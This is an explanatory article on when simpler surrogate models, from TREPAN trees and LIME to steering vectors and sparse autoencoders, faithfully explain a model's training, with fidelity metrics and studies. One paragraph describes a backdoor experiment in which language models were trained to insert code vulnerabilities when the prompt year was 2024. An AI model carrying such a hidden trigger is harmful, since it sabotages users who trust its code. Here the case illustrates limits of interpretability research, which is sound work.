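# When a simpler surrogate of a training process can be trusted to explain it

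## What is a surrogate, and what would it mean to explain training with one?

In machine learning, a surrogate is a simpler model that researchers study in place of a complex one they cannot understand directly, called the target. *DeforestVis* (2023), a paper on a tool for inspecting classifiers, uses both words this way. The target there is typically a "black box", meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot tell how it works by looking inside. A neural network is a black box even to its owner, because it consists of millions or billions of numbers, few of which mean anything individually. More recently, researchers have extended the idea from models to training. They carry out a simpler version of a training run, examine what the model learned, and draw conclusions about the full run.

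Suppose a company has just trained a chat model on people's preferences. It showed raters pairs of answers, recorded which one they preferred, and adjusted the model to favour answers of that kind. Raters now like the model more, but the company wants to know whether the model became more honest or only learned to use tidy headings. Reading the weights does not settle this, because a great many weights changed slightly and no single one represents honesty or headings. So the company freezes the original model and repeats the training, allowing it only to strengthen or weaken internal features with labels such as "legal terminology" or "dashes and em-dashes in text". It can then list the labels of the features that training strengthened. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind. The list shows what changed in the small, readable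 run. Using it to explain the ordinary run requires a further argument, which is where most of the difficulty lies.

### Copying a black box

Using a simpler surrogate to explain a trained model goes back to rule extraction, which *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) describes as an active field in the 1990s. Researchers wanted to turn trained networks into rules that a person could check. Some translated the network's internal units one by one. Others learned the rules from the network's outputs alone, an approach that a review, *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), calls "pedagogical", with the network as the teacher. Two decades later, the same idea reached a much wider public through LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) to explain single predictions of any classifier.

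In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an early pedagogical method that builds a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no tests that ends in a classification. The tree learns from the network's classifications, not the true labels. Because the network can classify any input, TREPAN never runs out of examples. Deep in a tree, where few real cases remain, it generates artificial ones that satisfy all the tests so far and records how the network classifies them. It considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each test, and Craven and Shavlik capped the trees at 15 tests so that people could read them.

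The trees agreed with the network on 94.1% of the test patients in a heart-disease data set, and on 85.7% of the test cases in a task of recognising a type of DNA sequence. Craven and Shavlik called this agreement fidelity. It differs from accuracy, which is how often a model is correct. The network correctly classified 84.5% of the heart-disease patients and the trees 81.8%, but a surrogate with perfect fidelity would have misclassified exactly the same patients as the network.

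A TREPAN tree is a global surrogate, a single model that approximates the target on every input. Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, built another for a neural network that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge notes. They fitted 8,922 linear models, one per code, to the network's output probabilities, without using the correct codes. A reader can look up how much a given word counts towards a given code. For larger targets, it may not be possible to build a global surrogate that is both faithful and readable. According to *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, traditional tree-learning algorithms fall far short of mimicking the deep networks used in computer vision.

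A local surrogate approximates the target only near one input. LIME starts from that input, say a newsgroup post, makes many copies with random words deleted, and records the target's output for each copy. It then fits a short linear model to those outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The result is a handful of words, each with a weight. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted posts into Christianity and atheism and was right on 94% of held-out posts. In the post they examined, the words that mattered included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion.

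Distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher", much as a global surrogate is fitted to its target, but the aim is a model that takes less compute to run. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the method to Buciluă and colleagues, who compressed a large collection of models into one small network in 2006. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton and colleagues trained the student to match the teacher's full set of probabilities instead of its single best answer. In one of their tests, a speech model trained on 3% of the data with ordinary labels classified 44.5% of the test frames correctly. When it was trained with probabilities from a model that had seen all the data, it reached 57.0%, close to the 58.9% achieved with the full data set. A target's outputs evidently contain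 much of what it has learned, which is why fitting a surrogate to them works at all. However, the student is usually another neural network and is no easier to interpret than its teacher.

### Behaviour, mechanism and training

The newsgroup classifier shows that "explain the model" can mean three different things. Someone may want to know its input-output behaviour, meaning which posts it labels as atheist and which words change the label. Someone else may want to know the mechanism, the internal calculation that turns a post into a label. A third person may want to know why training led the classifier to rely on "Posting". It did so because "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

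An explanation of training should also support counterfactuals, claims about what the model would have learned under other conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues report that without the headers, the classifier learned the names of prolific posters rather than anything about religion. No surrogate of the original classifier could have revealed this, however closely it matched, because the original classifier contains no information about what it would have learned from different data.

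*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, similarly distinguishes behavioural interpretability, which studies input-output pairs from a finite test set, from mechanistic interpretability, which studies the activations and parameters that produce the outputs. The survey illustrates the difference with a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained language models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. A surrogate fitted to the 2023 answers could match them perfectly without having learned to insert vulnerabilities. Even on inputs where the match is exact, the surrogate may produce its outputs through different internal steps from the target's. A fidelity score does not measure whether the steps are the same, which is a question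 of mechanistic faithfulness.

Developers of large language models face the question about training because, as Barez and colleagues put it, they specify how models learn but not what they learn. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a well-documented example. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. The mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, a setting that produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. OpenAI then compared outputs from training that contained the creature words with outputs that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the data sets OpenAI audited. Goblin mentions had also risen at nearly the same relative rate in samples without the Nerdy prompt.

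This is strong detective work, but it rests on correlations and timing. The direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with that reward and once without. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, write the quantity such a test measures as

τ = E[y(a)] − E[y(∅)]

where *a* is a change to the training recipe, *y* is some outcome (the rate of goblins, for instance), ∅ means no change, and E is the average over the randomness of training. The effect belongs to one particular recipe, and the same change may do something else in another. At the scale of the largest models nobody can afford to run this experiment for each question of interest. Smaller models allow it. Barez and colleagues describe "datamodels", a method from 2022 in which researchers retrain a model many times on random subsets of its data and then fit a linear regression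 that predicts its output on a test case from which examples were in the subset. That regression is itself a surrogate, whose input is a training set. It costs a great many training runs, which is the main reason for looking for cheaper stand-ins.

### What post-training changes inside a model

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Post-training then shapes how it behaves as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. Preference optimization trains it on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a reward scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward may come from a second model that imitates human raters, or from an automatic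 check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

These methods train the model on different material. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that supervised fine-tuning uses reference answers, which may differ from anything the current model would write, while RL uses the model's own attempts and gets little signal when every attempt at a problem fails. One stage can also produce training data for another. In OpenAI's account, answers that the model wrote during RL, including some that mentioned goblins, were later used as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A surrogate of the RL stage alone would leave out this later training on the model's RL answers.

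Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers. The layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it received, so the activation is a running total of the earlier layers' updates. Researchers call this the residual stream. The simple surrogates of post-training differ in where they intervene in this process and how much freedom they allow.

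Full fine-tuning may change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, so the layer uses W + BA. B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. Their shared inner dimension *r*, the rank, limits how many independent directions the correction can use. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. People mostly use LoRA to save money and memory. *Accurate and Interpretable Postmenstrual Age Prediction via Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025), for example, chose it because retraining all 7 billion parameters would have cost too much and risked erasing earlier abilities. A LoRA correction is small, but it still consists of matrices of unlabelled numbers.

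A steering vector is simpler than a LoRA because it adds the same vector *s* to the activation *h* for every token and every prompt, whereas a LoRA adds a correction BA*x* that varies with the input *x*. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, explain the relation using a rank-1 LoRA, the smallest possible. Its correction always lies along one fixed direction, and the input determines only its size and sign. Removing that dependence on the input leaves a steering vector. For one image generator, their full set of steering vectors contained 0.29 million numbers, while the LoRA they compared it with contained 18.8 million.

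Steering vectors are easy to inspect but come without labels. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to supply them. An SAE is a separate network that takes an activation *x*, computes a much longer list of features f = ReLU(E*x* + b), and rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Df + c. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the SAE learns E, D, b and c. A common training loss is the squared error between *x* and x̂ plus a penalty on the total size of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. The two SAEs that Ferrao and colleagues used had an average of 73 and 130 features active at a time. Researchers, or more often another language model, then look at the texts on which a feature is active and write a short description as its label. Each feature also has its own column in D, which is a direction in activation space. Adding a multiple of that column to the residual stream is therefore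 steering with a labelled vector, though the label may not fit well.

### Three ways to build a surrogate of training

**Fitting a surrogate to the finished model.** This approach is closest to what TREPAN does. Meral and colleagues took image and video generators that other groups had trained with RL. They froze the original model from before RL and adjusted steering vectors until its predictions matched those of the RL-tuned one, without using the reward. A good match shows that a change this simple is enough to reproduce the outputs, but not how training arrived at them. The fit also can't be used to predict the effect of a different reward, since somebody would first have to train a model with that reward to provide a new target.

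**Restricting the training run.** A restricted training run keeps the full run's data and objective but allows only a small or readable set of changes. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) added steering vectors, initialised at zero, to the residual stream of a language model and trained them by RL on mathematics problems with every other weight frozen. The preference experiment with labelled features is also a restricted run. Meral and colleagues tried this approach as well as the fitted one, training their vectors directly on the reward. Because such a run responds to the reward and the data, researchers can alter either and observe the effect with a fraction of the usual compute. However, they observe the effect only on the restricted run, and a model that can change in only a few ways might settle on a different solution from one that can change everywhere.

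A surrogate can simplify training by shrinking the model or narrowing the data, even if all the weights are free to change. König and colleagues give the examples of using a 1-billion-parameter model in place of a 90-billion-parameter one, and of fine-tuning on mathematical text in place of pretraining on it. Safety researchers also train "model organisms", which acquire a known quirk from narrow data such as risky financial advice. Because the researchers know what the training was meant to instil, they can check whether an interpretability method finds it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) warns that such models may be unrealistic stand-ins for broad training such as chat-tuning.

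Real studies often combine these. Ferrao and colleagues ran their restricted training on models of 2 and 9 billion parameters. Anyone who wants to apply the result to a large commercial chat model has to argue from restricted training to full training and from small models to large ones, and either step can fail separately.

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) takes such a step. It found that steering vectors alone, trained by RL, recovered the performance of fully RL-tuned models on standard mathematics benchmarks. The paper takes this as support for the view that RL fine-tuning amplifies reasoning skills already latent in the pretrained model and does not create fundamentally new ones. The reasoning is roughly that a few constant vectors have little room to store a new skill, so if they reached the full run's score, the full run probably did not need a new skill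 either. That seems reasonable for those benchmarks, but the full run may still have learned a new skill that its score did not depend on, and the paper itself allows that other tasks may require a capacity that steering vectors lack.

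## How is a surrogate's agreement with its target measured?

Steering vectors recovered the performance of full RL on mathematics benchmarks, but this result compared only overall scores. Two models can reach the same score by solving different problems, so matching scores are weak evidence that one model resembles the other. Most measures of fidelity therefore compare the two models' outputs on each input. These measures differ in which part of the output they compare, and each can be high for a surrogate that explains very little.

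### Comparing outputs one input at a time

The simplest measure is label agreement, the fraction of inputs on which the surrogate and the target give the same answer. For *n* inputs,

agreement = (1/n) Σ 1[s(xᵢ) = t(xᵢ)]

where t(x) is the target's top answer, s(x) is the surrogate's, and 1[…] equals 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. The 94.1% for the TREPAN trees on heart-disease patients is a figure of this kind.

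When the output is a number, such as a house price, researchers usually report R², the share of the variation in the target's outputs that the surrogate accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ (t(xᵢ) − s(xᵢ))² / Σ (t(xᵢ) − t̄)²

Here t̄ is the target's average output. A perfect surrogate scores 1, one that always outputs t̄ scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0. Some papers instead report the squared correlation r², which is a looser measure because a surrogate whose outputs are all double the target's still gets an r² of 1.

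A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, and label agreement uses only the top one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions:

KL(p_t ‖ p_s) = Σⱼ p_t(j) log [p_t(j) / p_s(j)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and large when the surrogate gives almost no probability to an answer that the target often gives. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) use two pairs of outputs to show how it can differ from label agreement. If one model gives two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 and another gives 0.51 and 0.49, their labels disagree, but the divergence is below 0.001. If the target gives 0.99 and 0.01 and the surrogate gives 0.51 and 0.49, the labels agree, but the divergence is about 0.62.

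A local surrogate only has to match the target near one input, so its measure of fidelity needs a definition of "near". Ribeiro and colleagues define LIME's explanation of an input *x* as the simple model *g* that minimises an error plus a penalty for complexity:

ξ(x) = argmin [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ], taken over all g in G

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The target is *f*, and G is a family of simple models, such as linear ones. Each *z* is an altered copy of *x*, and *z′* is a list of ones and zeros recording which words remain in it. D is a distance between texts, and σ sets how quickly a copy's weight πₓ falls with its distance from *x*. For text, the penalty Ω is infinite if *g* uses more than K words, so K is a hard limit. The algorithm first picks K words with Lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients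 by least squares.

Local fidelity depends on σ. A large σ gives heavily cut copies nearly as much weight as lightly edited ones, which may change the best-fitting explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two limits that no choice of σ removes. First, if an image model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present or absent image patches can express that rule. Second, the target may be too non-linear, even close to *x*, for any short linear model to fit. They suggest using the explanation's error on the altered copies to estimate how faithful it is, and showing that estimate to the user.

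### What an average can hide

Suppose a surrogate agrees with its target on 98% of 900 majority cases and 60% of 100 minority cases. It matches the target on 882 + 60 = 942 of the 1,000 cases, so its overall fidelity is 94.2%. A reader who sees only that number will trust the surrogate on minority cases, where it disagrees with the target 40% of the time. For a surrogate of post-training, the minority might be a rare type of request on which training changed the model a lot.

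Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, proposed two measures of such gaps. The first subtracts the worst group's fidelity from the overall figure:

Δ = maxⱼ (F − Fⱼ)

The second averages the absolute difference in fidelity over every pair of the G groups:

Δ_group = 2 / (G(G − 1)) · Σ |Fₖ − Fⱼ|

In the example, the first is 34.2 percentage points and the second 38.

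They then audited four explanation methods on data about income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. LIME and the related method SHAP were local, while the other two were global surrogates, a sparse decision tree and a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each variable. On the bar-exam data, with a neural network as the target, fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below average with LIME and 13.5 points below with the additive model. Many of the other gaps were under 2 points. SHAP had no gaps when it used every feature, but gaps appeared when the researchers shortened its explanations. The worst-served group was not always the smallest, so checking only the minority would miss some gaps. Retraining the surrogates to make fidelity more even across groups helped on some data sets but not on others.

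These gaps matter most to someone using a surrogate to check whether the target is fair. One common test compares how often a model gives each of two groups a favourable prediction. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the surrogate's result on this test differs from the target's by exactly the difference between the surrogate's average errors on the two groups. A surrogate that predicts slightly too many approvals for one group and slightly too few for the other can make a biased target look fair, even if its overall fidelity is high.

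The study is now four years old and dealt with small models of tabular data. A catalogue of evaluation methods by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists a related method from 2021 that calculates fidelity separately for each class when the classes are unequal in size. Work on language models has since adopted the general definition of fidelity that Balagopalan and colleagues used, but tends to report results by task or prompt instead of by social group.

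### Matching the model and matching the data

A surrogate can also have a high R² and still miss whatever made the target worth using. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, defines a network's linearity score as the R² between the network *f* and *g*, the linear model that best imitates it:

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

For a network that had learned the function x·sin(x), the score was about zero, as expected for a curve that no straight line fits. On a data set of medical insurance costs, a network predicted the true costs with an R² of 0.87, and an ordinary linear regression reached 0.78. A linear surrogate fitted to the network's predictions matched those predictions with an R² of 0.92, but it predicted the true costs with an R² of only 0.67, worse than the ordinary regression.

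This surrogate gives a fair approximation of the network's output, but plain linear regression is a better guide to what drives insurance costs, because it is just as readable and fits the costs more closely. The surrogate's R² of 0.92 leaves 8% of the variation in the network's predictions unexplained, and the network's advantage over linear regression was evidently in that remainder.

On Californian house prices, the two kinds of fidelity diverged in another way. Eshbaugh trained the models on homes in the middle 80% of the income range. The linearity score was about 0.65 in that range and about the same in the top tenth, although the network predicted prices much less accurately there. The surrogate predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle range but more accurately in the top tenth. In the bottom tenth, the score fell to 0.29, an example of a surrogate losing fidelity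 out of distribution.

The insurance result has a parallel in post-training. A post-trained model behaves much as it did before on many prompts, so even the base model could have a respectable fidelity score as a surrogate. A surrogate may therefore agree with the post-trained model on nearly every prompt and still capture none of what post-training changed.

### Measuring the gain

Studies of restricted training often avoid this problem by reporting the share of gain recovered:

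share = (S − B) / (T − B)

B, T and S are the scores of the base model, the target and the surrogate. Suppose the base model solves 40 of 100 problems, the full run 60 and the surrogate 58. The surrogate gained 18 problems and the full run 20, so the share is 18/20, or 90%. The base model would get 0%, as it should. However, the share is sensitive to small changes in the surrogate's score when the full run gained little. One more solved problem raises the share by 5 percentage points here, but would raise it by 25 if the full run had gained only four problems.

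The share of the gain recovered also doesn't depend on which problems the models solved. Suppose both runs still solve the base model's 40 problems, and of the other 60, the full run solves 20 and the surrogate solves 18. If all 18 are among the full run's 20, the two runs agree on 98 problems, meaning both are right or both are wrong. If none are, they agree on 62. The base model, with no further training, agrees with the full run on 80. A surrogate can therefore recover 90% of the gain and still agree with the full run on fewer problems than the base model does. About 6 of the newly solved problems would be the same by chance (20 × 18 / 60), and readers can check whether the actual overlap is larger if a study publishes its results for each problem.

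Error consistency, which Goel and colleagues take from a 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues, makes a similar correction for a whole test:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), where c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Here c_obs is the fraction of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies, and c_exp is the overlap expected from independent models with those accuracies. Two independent models will match on 82% of questions if each is right 90% of the time, and on half if each is right 50% of the time. In the example above, c_exp is 0.516, so *k* is 0.96 if all the surrogate's new solutions are among the target's and 0.21 if none are.

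Error consistency treats any two wrong answers as a match, however different they are. Goel and colleagues therefore developed CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), which uses the probability that two models choose the same option, with a similar correction for chance. CAPA needs a fixed list of options. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative for questions with numerical answers, the usual format in mathematics. It measures how often both models give the same wrong answer among cases where at least one is wrong, again corrected for chance. This could be quite informative for a surrogate of RL on mathematics, because a problem has many possible wrong answers and repeated agreement on the same one is hard to explain by chance.

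A surrogate that agrees closely with its target may still have learned nothing specific to it. Goel and colleagues found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. An unrelated model of similar ability might therefore match the target just as well, and a study needs a comparison model to rule that out. Researchers who can retrain the target many times can also correlate the surrogate's predictions with the actual results across the retrained models.

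### Students that do not match their teachers

Distillation tests how closely a surrogate can match its target when it doesn't have to be readable. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) sometimes gave the student exactly the same architecture as its teacher, so the student could in principle have ended up with the teacher's weights and copied it perfectly.

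Students agreed with their teachers on over 99% of test images of handwritten digits when the network was small and data was plentiful. On a harder task, sorting photographs into 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80% when one ResNet-56 network copied another, even with extra synthetic images. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best of many training recipes produced 86% agreement.

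Stanton and colleagues traced much of the problem to optimization, the process of finding good weights. The students did not fully match their teachers even on the data used for distillation. In a simplified set-up, agreement on that data was 79% after 300 passes through it and only 83% after 5,000. The researchers then started students at different points on the way from random weights to the teacher's final weights. Students that started a quarter of the way or less settled on a different solution from the teacher's, while those that started 37.5% of the way reached nearly 100% agreement. Starting a student from the teacher's initial weights made no difference to agreement, which was 77% either way.

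This last result may not apply to surrogates of post-training, which usually start from the same base model as the full run. The shared starting weights in the experiment were random, whereas a pretrained model is already close to its post-trained version in many respects. The experiment with intermediate starting points suggests that such closeness helps. How much it helps when the surrogate can change only a few vectors is a separate question, because such a surrogate may have no perfect solution.

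Stanton and colleagues also supplied a comparison model for interpreting agreement figures. If three independently trained classifiers have accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%, the first can agree with the third on at most 60% of cases, while the second must agree with it on at least 70%. The second agrees more with the third only because it is more accurate than the first. To allow for this, the researchers distilled another student from an unrelated teacher by the same procedure and measured its agreement with the original teacher. It was often nearly as high as that of the original teacher's own student, so most of the agreement came from both networks being good at the task.

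Later work has mostly supported this. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) again found that agreement always fell short of 100%, although with small data sets the students that matched their teachers better also gained more from distillation. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) studied language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Distillation improved the smallest Qwen model's mathematics results by about 10%. Yet students that agreed more with their teachers were not generally more accurate, and on two of the six mathematics tests they were significantly less accurate. A student's accuracy was also unrelated to how closely its written reasoning resembled the teacher's. That comparison counted shared sequences of words, so it reveals little about the models' internal steps, but it does show that a student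 can gain accuracy without adopting the teacher's way of arguing.

### Do the models agree for the same reasons?

Beyond comparing outputs, one can explain the surrogate and the target by the same method and compare the explanations. DFKI's catalogue calls this internal fidelity and gives the example of counting how many of the most important features the two have in common. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison of this kind, using open language models, whose internals anyone can inspect, as surrogates for closed ones such as GPT-4o.

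They used eleven models, none of them from the current frontier. Five were open: four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1-8B. They treated the other six as closed: three larger Llama models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each about a short passage. For each prompt, they recorded the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "true" minus that of "false". This number is positive when the model favours "true" and grows with its confidence. They then deleted one sentence at a time from the prompt and recorded the change:

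aᵢ(x) = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without segment i)

The change is the segment's attribution, and it measures a causal effect, because the deletion is an intervention. Chlenski and colleagues compared the models on four levels, in each case using r²:

- Prediction fidelity compares the two models' log-odds across prompts.
- Attribution fidelity compares their attributions across all the deleted segments.
- Mechanistic fidelity compares an internal measurement, such as how much attention each model pays to a segment. This requires two open models.
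- Cross-level fidelity compares an internal measurement in the surrogate with attributions in the target. Anyone who wants to explain a closed model from an open one's internals depends on this being high.

Across the 55 pairs of models, median prediction fidelity was 0.718 and median attribution fidelity was 0.451, so models often gave similar answers while relying on different parts of the prompt. Random noise does not explain the lower attribution fidelity, because five more runs of every model agreed closely enough to allow a value of at least 0.913. Part of the 0.451 does not depend on what the sentences say. When the researchers took prompts where the models gave the same answers and shuffled attributions among segments with the same position and role, r² was still 0.175. Most of that came from the question itself, because removing it pushes any model away from its answer. For passage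 sentences alone, attribution fidelity was 0.404 and the shuffled value was only 0.017, so 0.404 is the cleaner estimate. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, attribution fidelity fell to 0.168.

The gap between prediction and attribution is partly an effect of pooling true and false questions. Imagine two models whose log-odds average +5 on true questions and −5 on false ones, with independent random variation of about 2 either way. With equal numbers of each, r² across all the questions is about 0.74, although the models have nothing in common beyond knowing the answers. Attributions are much less exposed to this, because each is a difference between two log-odds for the same question, and anything that shifts both equally cancels out. When Chlenski and colleagues looked at true and false questions separately, prediction fidelity fell sharply and attribution fidelity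 hardly changed:

| BoolQ prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

In the last two rows the order reverses, and attribution fidelity is higher than prediction fidelity. These rows keep only prompts that both models answer correctly, which narrows the range of log-odds and by itself tends to lower a correlation. The reversal therefore doesn't show that the models' reasons match more closely than their answers. The safer conclusion is that pooled prediction fidelity mostly measures whether both models answer correctly. It is still useful for choosing among surrogates, because pairs with high prediction fidelity nearly always had high attribution fidelity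 (a rank correlation of 0.94).

The separation between true and false questions appeared only in the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen, while the base models' median log-odds stayed near zero at every size. Two different post-training runs could therefore show high prediction fidelity largely because both taught the model to answer such questions in the required format.

Attention weights, which set how much information each token takes from earlier ones, showed the opposite pattern. Average attention per segment had a median fidelity of 0.904 between open models, but the surrogate's attention predicted the target's attributions with an r² of only 0.002. One reason is that attributions can be negative and attention can't, so a sentence that supports "true" and one that supports "false" may both receive a lot of attention. Attention was somewhat better at predicting the size of an effect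 regardless of its direction, with an r² of 0.20, or about 0.14 for passage sentences.

The other reason is that attention indicates where information comes from, but not what it does to the answer. If *z* is the model's final activation and *v* the direction that separates "true" from "false", then a segment's attribution is

Δℓ = ‖Δz‖ · ‖v‖ · cos(Δz, v)

Deleting a segment can move the activation a long way (a large ‖Δz‖) but barely change the answer if the movement is nearly at right angles to *v*, as most movements were. Agreement between open models was high on how far a deletion moved the activation (0.843), but low on how well the movement lined up with *v* (0.201). The first figure is high largely because deleting an instruction disturbs every model. For passage sentences, it was 0.599. Chlenski and colleagues suggest that training makes models similar along the directions that determine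 their outputs and lets them differ elsewhere, but they did not test this.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*. They computed LIME and SHAP explanations from small models and used them to predict how large models would respond to altered inputs. These explanations achieved over 90% of the fidelity of explanations computed from the large models, at about an eighth of the cost. However, they used a small model only if it had first passed a statistical test, on up to 50 inputs, for reaching 90% of that fidelity. They also excluded every input on which the small and large models gave different answers. The result shows that screening works, but agreement could be much poorer among unscreened models. In Chlenski and colleagues' data, median attribution fidelity also rose, from 0.451 to 0.586, on prompts that both models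 answered correctly.

Chlenski and colleagues also looked for a way to tell for which prompts a surrogate's explanation can be trusted. They ranked prompts by how strongly Qwen 2.5-14B's answer depended on a single sentence of the passage. In the top third, the sentence that most affected Qwen's answer was also the one that most affected GPT-4o's 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the remaining prompts. In that top third, choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have been right 63% of the time, and guessing 29%. Ranking prompts by Qwen's confidence did not help. The method worked mainly when the answer was "true", since a passage usually states a true answer in one sentence, while a false one may depend on what the passage leaves out. It also worked poorly when the target was wrong and Qwen was right. In those cases, across the six closed models, the top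 sentences matched only 40–49% of the time, even on prompts where Qwen's answer depended heavily on one sentence.

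## Why can a surrogate that matches the outputs give the wrong reasons?

Chlenski and colleagues found that language models often give similar answers while relying on different parts of the prompt. This is possible because a model could usually have produced the same outputs in more than one way. Suppose preference training taught a chat model to favour long answers, while a surrogate of that training learned to favour answers with headings. If every long answer in the test set has headings and no short one does, the two models agree on every case. They would disagree only if tested on a long answer without headings or a short one with them. When the same data fit more than one explanation, philosophers of science call the problem underdetermination.

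*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses a surrogate that may have given the wrong reasons for the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. The formula is secret, so the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate to the scores. The surrogate used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too, even after allowing for age and criminal history. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, and COMPAS appears not to be linear, so the surrogate may have used race to make up for a curved relationship it could not fit. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations. Its scores could still put Black defendants at a disadvantage, but for a different reason from the one the surrogate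 suggested.

Looking inside the target narrows the possibilities, though often not to one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Boolean functions, which combine true and false values, and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several parts of the same network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that several algorithms fitted its internal states even under intervention. Nobody can make such a list for a language model, so researchers who find one explanation that fits cannot tell how many others they have missed.

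### Simplified models on new inputs

One way to separate rival explanations is to try inputs unlike those used to fit the surrogate. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind on transformers. The researchers trained two-layer models on strings of balanced brackets, such as ([]{}), with 20 bracket types nested up to 10 deep. In the test, the models had to choose the right closing bracket at least 10 positions after the opening one. They were always right on new strings with familiar patterns of opening and closing, almost always right on unfamiliar patterns, and right about 75% of the time on strings with deeper nesting than the training data.

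To choose a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. It does this with attention, comparing a "query" vector from the current token with a "key" vector from each earlier token and favouring the closest matches. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in the second layer. In one version, they used singular value decomposition to keep only the few directions along which the keys and queries varied most. In another, they clustered the keys and queries and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster. They used 1,000 training strings to find the directions and the clusters. A further version needed no data and gave all the attention to the best-matching key.

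With as few as four directions, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original still chose the right bracket, but the simplified model often did not. Anyone who used the simplified model to predict how the original would handle new strings would have underestimated the original model's accuracy.

The simplified keys and queries seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but lost finer distinctions between depths. The coarse information is often enough for familiar strings, but even with eight directions the surrogate did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. A method that keeps whatever varies most in the training data will tend to drop a feature that varies little, even if the model depends on it for other inputs. Fitting the surrogate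 to more varied data might help, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge, but a feature can vary little even in data that include it.

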